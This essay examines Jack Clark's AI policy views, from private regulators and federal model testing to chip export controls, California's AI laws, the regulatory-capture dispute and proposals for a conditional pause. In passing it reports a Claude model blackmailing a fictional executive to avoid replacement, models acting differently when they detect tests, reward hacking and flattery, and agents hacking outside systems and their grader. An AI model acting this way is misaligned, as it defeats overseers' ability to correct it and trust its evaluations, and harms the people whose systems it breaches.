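For self-driving cars, a government might begin by setting a maximum accident rate. It would license several private regulators that had shown their methods could meet the target, and require every car company to hire one. The regulator might demand data from the cars, use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour, and fine companies that broke its rules. A company could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but the maximum accident rate would stay the same. The government would track accidents and could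 suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many.

A market is attractive because it could draw money and engineers into regulation. Clark and Hadfield imagine OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to become a start-up that sells regulatory tools. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later paper on the idea, adds that people who work in an industry notice problems that a government's list of known harms would miss.

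Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that the scheme risks regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. A private regulator earns its income from the companies it supervises, so it has a reason to go easy on them. They examine two failures of mixed public and private oversight, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They answer that governments must check results and be ready to revoke licences. Rival regulators would also have an incentive to expose cheating, and officials would watch perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

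That answer is reasonable where failures are frequent enough to count. The scheme suits drones and banking better than the systems that worry Clark most. Officials can compare the accident rates of two regulators' clients every month, but two regulators' records on preventing an AI-assisted pandemic would both be perfect until one of them failed. Clark and Hadfield also concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, and few companies train frontier models.

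### From the Security Council to federal testing

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, with Clark as one of two invited experts. According to the official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), he told governments that they could not leave AI development solely to private companies. He asked them to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He thinks AI systems should be evaluated, as people in critical jobs are. At the time there were no standards for testing frontier models for misuse or safety, which gave companies an information advantage over governments. Clark warned that without such tests, governments risked regulatory capture.

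Clark (2023) published the speech in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* and added, more pointedly, that even a complete solution to AI safety might not mean much if AI still concentrated power, because society would become so unstable. That is a striking claim from a co-founder of Anthropic, but his main proposal would do little about concentrated power, because tests can reveal a dangerous model without changing who owns the safe ones.

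By June 2025 the US government had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) asked the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party to invest in CAISI's ability to test models for national security risks and unintended behaviour. As an example of unintended behaviour, he cited an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers that September, Clark (2025) urged Congress to authorise CAISI permanently, hire people who understood both AI and national security, and widen access to classified computing.

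Clark argued that the most useful tests are secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. On some public benchmarks, the May 2025 version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared to be approaching the frontier, but on most of Anthropic's own tests it was about six months behind. It also refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark offered this as a contrast between American and Chinese practice, but the Claude models refused only about half the questions, so American models evidently need the same scrutiny.

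Under a voluntary agreement from August 2024, NIST can test Anthropic's models before release, but Clark stresses in his testimony that Anthropic "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". A bad result would alert officials but would not give them any power to stop the release.

Clark also told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States needed a federal framework built on transparency and on stronger safety and security at AI companies. He wanted companies to share more data on their systems' economic effects, and pointed out that the US Census Bureau already asks manufacturers how many industrial robot arms they buy. In his written testimony, he criticised DeepSeek for having no published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and said every US frontier laboratory had one.

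### China and the export of chips

At the UN, Clark called for governments to make powerful AI a shared endeavour. Two years later he told the Select Committee that America had to win the race to build it, because AI from authoritarian countries would inevitably be authoritarian. He added that winning would not be enough without safety. He first asked for stronger controls on exporting advanced chips to China. He also wanted restrictions on exporting the weights, or parameters, of certain models, and more money for enforcement.

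Clark says the competition "fundamentally runs on compute". In his September answers he cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power to match American results. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

In those answers, Clark opposed the government's decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China. The H20 shows how hard it is to control compute using a single metric. Its fast memory makes it well suited to inference, which means running finished models. Clark cited an estimate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that it outperformed the restricted H100 at inference by 20%. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. At the hearing, Clark had said that the Commerce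 Department needed more technical staff to design the controls and monitor compliance.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, arguing that they cost American companies sales and pushed China to develop its own chips. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Beall cited an estimate that about 100,000 advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, raised the concern that keeping American chips out of China might slow the spread of American AI. Clark replied that American cloud companies could supply compute abroad if they had the security to know it was not reaching rivals. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist on the same panel, supported the controls but expected China to improve despite them. He thought similar controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and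 few people had it.

DeepSeek's progress complicates Clark's case for chip export controls. By Anthropic's assessment, R1 cut the American lead from 18 months to 6 while controls were in force. Clark called the narrowing temporary and said DeepSeek had probably obtained its chips before the government tightened the rules in October 2023. But by his own figures, the updated model was also about six months behind, so the lead had not yet recovered.

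Later evidence on hardware is more favourable to him. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If the controls had mainly helped Chinese chipmakers, the gap should be closing, so the case that the controls limit China's compute is fairly strong. How much the shortage holds back Chinese models is less clear, since laboratories can offset some of it with more efficient training.

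Chips also need electricity. Before the hearing, Clark told Semafor that China's nuclear construction put it in a strong position and that America should build most of its data centres at home (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025). Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027.

### California's laws and federal preemption

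Most of the record on legislation consists of Anthropic's positions, which Clark helped to present as head of policy but which are not always his personal views. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Anthropic withheld its support in July and asked for amendments. It wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed safety standards before any harm occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous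 as the large ones it covered.

Anthropic endorsed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it later that month. The law keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
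| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Refrain from retaliating against employees who warn of catastrophic risks | All frontier developers |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Revenue above $500 million |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Revenue above $500 million |

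Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to report on internal use covers models that the 2021 monitoring plan would have missed. But SB 53 doesn't require government tests or outside audits, and each developer writes its own framework, so the law requires only disclosure. Anthropic already published such a framework, which made the law easy for it to support. However, the revenue threshold exempts small rivals from the heaviest duties, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made against the company soon afterwards.

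Clark would rather have one national standard. At the June 2025 hearing, members of Congress asked him about federal preemption, in which national law overrides state laws. He called a federal framework ideal, but said that without one, the country should keep the option of acting at the state level. Six days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

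President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a national standard for Congress. The order does not repeal any state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Clark's position depends on what would replace laws like it. He asked Congress for a federal statute with transparency requirements. Preemption without them would create the vacuum he warned about, in which a single accident could lead to "really, really extreme overregulation".

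## The argument for fear, its critics and the option to slow down

Clark expects a crisis that could lead to such overregulation. He said so in October 2025 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, in a speech he published in Import AI as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He wants companies to disclose what they know before the crisis comes. Most of the speech explains why he thinks some fear is justified.

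### Why Clark is afraid

The optimism in the title is mainly about capability. Clark expects AI to go further than almost anyone predicts, because ten years of scaling have made him less sceptical. He also hopes people can align such systems, but he isn't certain they will.

Clark's fear starts with how developers make AI systems. He calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". Engineers choose the data, the design and the training method, but nobody writes the resulting abilities into the program. Clark says smarter systems also develop more complicated goals, and that they behave strangely when those goals don't fit what people want in a given situation. He has a friend who, during manic episodes, announces that he will go to work in Antarctica or sell everything he owns. Clark tells him to go to sleep and see how he feels tomorrow, and suggests that a chatbot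 of the time would instead have told him he was absolutely right.

Clark also worries about signs of situational awareness, where a model behaves as if it knows that it is an AI system or that someone is testing it. These signs had increased sharply in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which is awkward for Clark because tests are central to what he asks of governments. Finally, AI had begun to write parts of the tools and training systems for its successors.

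The points about training and successors hold up well, and Anthropic's later figures on how much of its code Claude writes have strengthened the second. Clark goes too far when he infers that an increasingly self-aware system "will surely eventually be prone to thinking" about how it might want to be designed. A model can act as if it has recognised a test without having any preference about its own design. A few lines later he makes the safer claim that no system does this today, but he can't rule it out in future.

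In the discussion after the speech, Clark said that the question of AI sentience made no difference to his feelings or policy ideas, because the behaviour is equally worrying whether it comes from real self-awareness or an odd imitation of a person. He is right, since a model that hides a fault during a test does the same damage either way.

His imagery is less careful. He compares humanity to a child who fears the shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He warns that anyone who believes the creatures aren't real is "guaranteed to lose". This leaves little room for people who regard AI as an ordinary but hazardous technology, some of whom would support the same policies.

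Clark's policy proposals are modest. He describes his wife's relative, a schoolteacher, who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and screaming at it to no effect. He thinks people in AI should spend less time explaining their own fears and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public. He thinks people should then force companies like his to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and children, and publish details of misaligned systems. Disclosure is a reasonable response to dangers that nobody can rule out, because it does little harm if the fear proves mistaken, but it is a weak remedy if the dangers are real. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs were "not enough".

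### How far the boat race carries over

To show how goals go wrong, Clark retells an experiment that he and Amodei described in December 2016 in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats whatever earns a reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

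Clark says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained to "be helpful in the context of the conversation". They are alike in that the developer rewards something measurable that stands in for what the developer wants. Research that Clark covers in the same issue of Import AI shows how this could produce flattery. Researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. A developer who trains a model on ratings like these will reward flattery, much as the game rewarded hitting the same targets again and again.

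But some differences between the boat program and language models are reassuring. The boat program had no concept of a race, whereas a language model has learned from human writing what people usually want and can explain why driving in circles misses the point, so developers can correct many faults with an instruction. Other differences make language models more worrying. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the fault, while a model with situational awareness might show it only when no test is running. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen reward produces behaviour nobody intended, but it doesn't show that AI systems acquire lasting goals of their own or that they would resist when developers tried to change them.

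A closer parallel came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that Gizmodo described as supposedly secure. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Trying to hack the grader is the same fault the boat showed, but in a far more capable system. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident supports his worry about the agents' behaviour, but his timing depends on a forecast of how quickly their abilities will grow.

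### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded on X within days of Clark's speech. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

The charge can be serious even if Clark's fear is sincere. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one, so an expense that Anthropic hardly notices could put a startup out of business. State laws multiply that cost. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a startup that sells nationwide has to work out which of the resulting laws apply to it. Amodei later called for the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*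 argues that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford such testing, and that restricting open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would hurt smaller firms. Clark's accusers can also quote his speech, in which he said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

Clark replied on X that working with startups had taught Anthropic the value of simple rules with a threshold to protect small companies. He compared transparency to labels on food and medicine, and repeated that he would prefer a federal standard. Amodei said in a statement the following week that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

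On California's SB 53, the law that Anthropic endorsed, Clark and Amodei have the stronger argument. The law places no frontier-developer duties on startups that build products on Claude or train their own models below its compute threshold. A smaller company above the threshold is exempt from the heaviest duties, and if it can pay for a training run of that size, it can afford the remaining paperwork. Sacks has a better point about the patchwork of state laws. Anthropic did not write most of those thousand bills, but Clark had defended the states' freedom to act while there was no federal law.

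Amodei's point about customers applies to startups that buy Claude, but not to those that train competing models or build on free ones. Sacks focused on these other startups in July 2026, when critics were alleging that the developers of Chinese open models had stolen intellectual property. He argued on the All-In Podcast that calling such models tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). He pointed out that two American startups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Anthropic was asking for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to a post by Willison. Even without a ban, a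 crackdown could frighten American companies away from any model under suspicion.

Sacks had left his White House post in March and was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied that some regulation entrenches large companies while some restrains them, and that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reported.

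In September, after Amodei had called for slower development, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down on their own. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had drawn attention to AI safety.

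The cartel objection is the strongest of these. If the leading companies agree to limit progress, they keep their lead, so a slowdown would have to leave weaker competitors free to catch up. Product liability is less convincing as a complete answer, because courts act after the harm and no company can pay damages greater than it is worth. Anthropic was closer to Sacks's view in 2024, when it asked California to amend SB 1047.

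### Warning of a race and running in it

Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little about the dangers it describes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and had been telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

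These critics can point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable, had committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. It withdrew its promise to stop regardless of competitors when competition had made stopping difficult, which is when such a promise matters most.

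On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Signers with such different views may agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but disagree about what it should do instead.

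The statement appeared the day before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and critics had been suspicious about timing since the summer. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that *When AI builds itself* came out days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Tom's Hardware asked whether the piece was bluster and noted that Anthropic was "also teaching its AI to build itself". A warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to escape control also advertises it. But such a warning invites regulation, which investors dislike, and Clark was publishing similar worries in 2016 and 2019, before Anthropic existed. The listing may explain the timing of a particular essay better than it explains the fear. Clark does have a great deal to gain from the company's success, even though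 he has pledged to give away most of his equity.

Amodei's defence, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is a "Race to the Top", in which he argues that a successful company with good safety practices pushes others to copy them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Hiring may well spread practices that require little sacrifice, but a commitment to pause requires a great deal, and when Anthropic explained why it dropped its own, it assumed that competitors would not stop as well.

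### The conditional pause

In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark call for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that society and alignment research can keep up. They "expect" that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Fortune (2026) reported the essay as a call for an industrywide pause, which is more than they asked for.

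Several other well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the rest had really stopped. Favaro and Clark think even detecting a violation would be much harder than in other kinds of arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and electricity it needs have many other uses, and a company that cheats might take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that verification is possible. They concede that such systems took decades to build and that there will not be that much time for AI.

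In September, Amodei proposed a partial answer, in which outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would examine its training processes as well as its finished models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators can check only the companies that let them in, so they can't find a secret training run elsewhere.

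Favaro and Clark do not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, though they acknowledge that a credible plan has to settle all three. An earlier proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, is much more definite. A developer would stop certain work whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause related work, and all of them would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. However, the plan depends on these tests, and a model with situational awareness might recognise that it is being tested.

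A single laboratory could pause tomorrow, but Favaro and Clark argue that this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would change which laboratory leads without starting the wider public deliberation they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so both carry on, even though both would prefer that everyone stopped. Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem" on NPR in September, according to Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026).

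The argument is sound for a complete halt, but it is harder to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, a pause by the leading company should put at least some pressure on them. Companies can also take smaller steps without an agreement. Anthropic halted some of its testing after finding that its models had hacked outside systems, and NPR (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing some development. Outside researchers told NPR, which receives money from Anthropic, that they doubted the companies would regulate themselves effectively.

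Clark told the BBC in June that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026)). With a brake, he said, people might one day choose to pause AI research and absorb the changes to society while keeping the benefits for medicine and biology. In July he signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

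Amodei is less keen on stopping. He once called a pause "just not possible" on the podcast *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, citing geopolitical adversaries and the trillions of dollars of capital behind opposition to even mild restraint. He now supports slowing down. His November essay proposes laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". If he is right that a pause is infeasible, nobody can build the brake pedal Clark wants.

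Two years earlier, Clark himself opposed a worldwide halt. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote in a passage that Willison quotes, and he warned against using imagined future risks to justify action in the present. His new position is partly consistent with this, since he asks for the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. The evidence has also changed, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. But the power to stop AI research would be about the largest a government could acquire over the industry, and by his own reasoning it would be hard to take back. He and Favaro therefore leave a serious gap by not saying what would end a pause.
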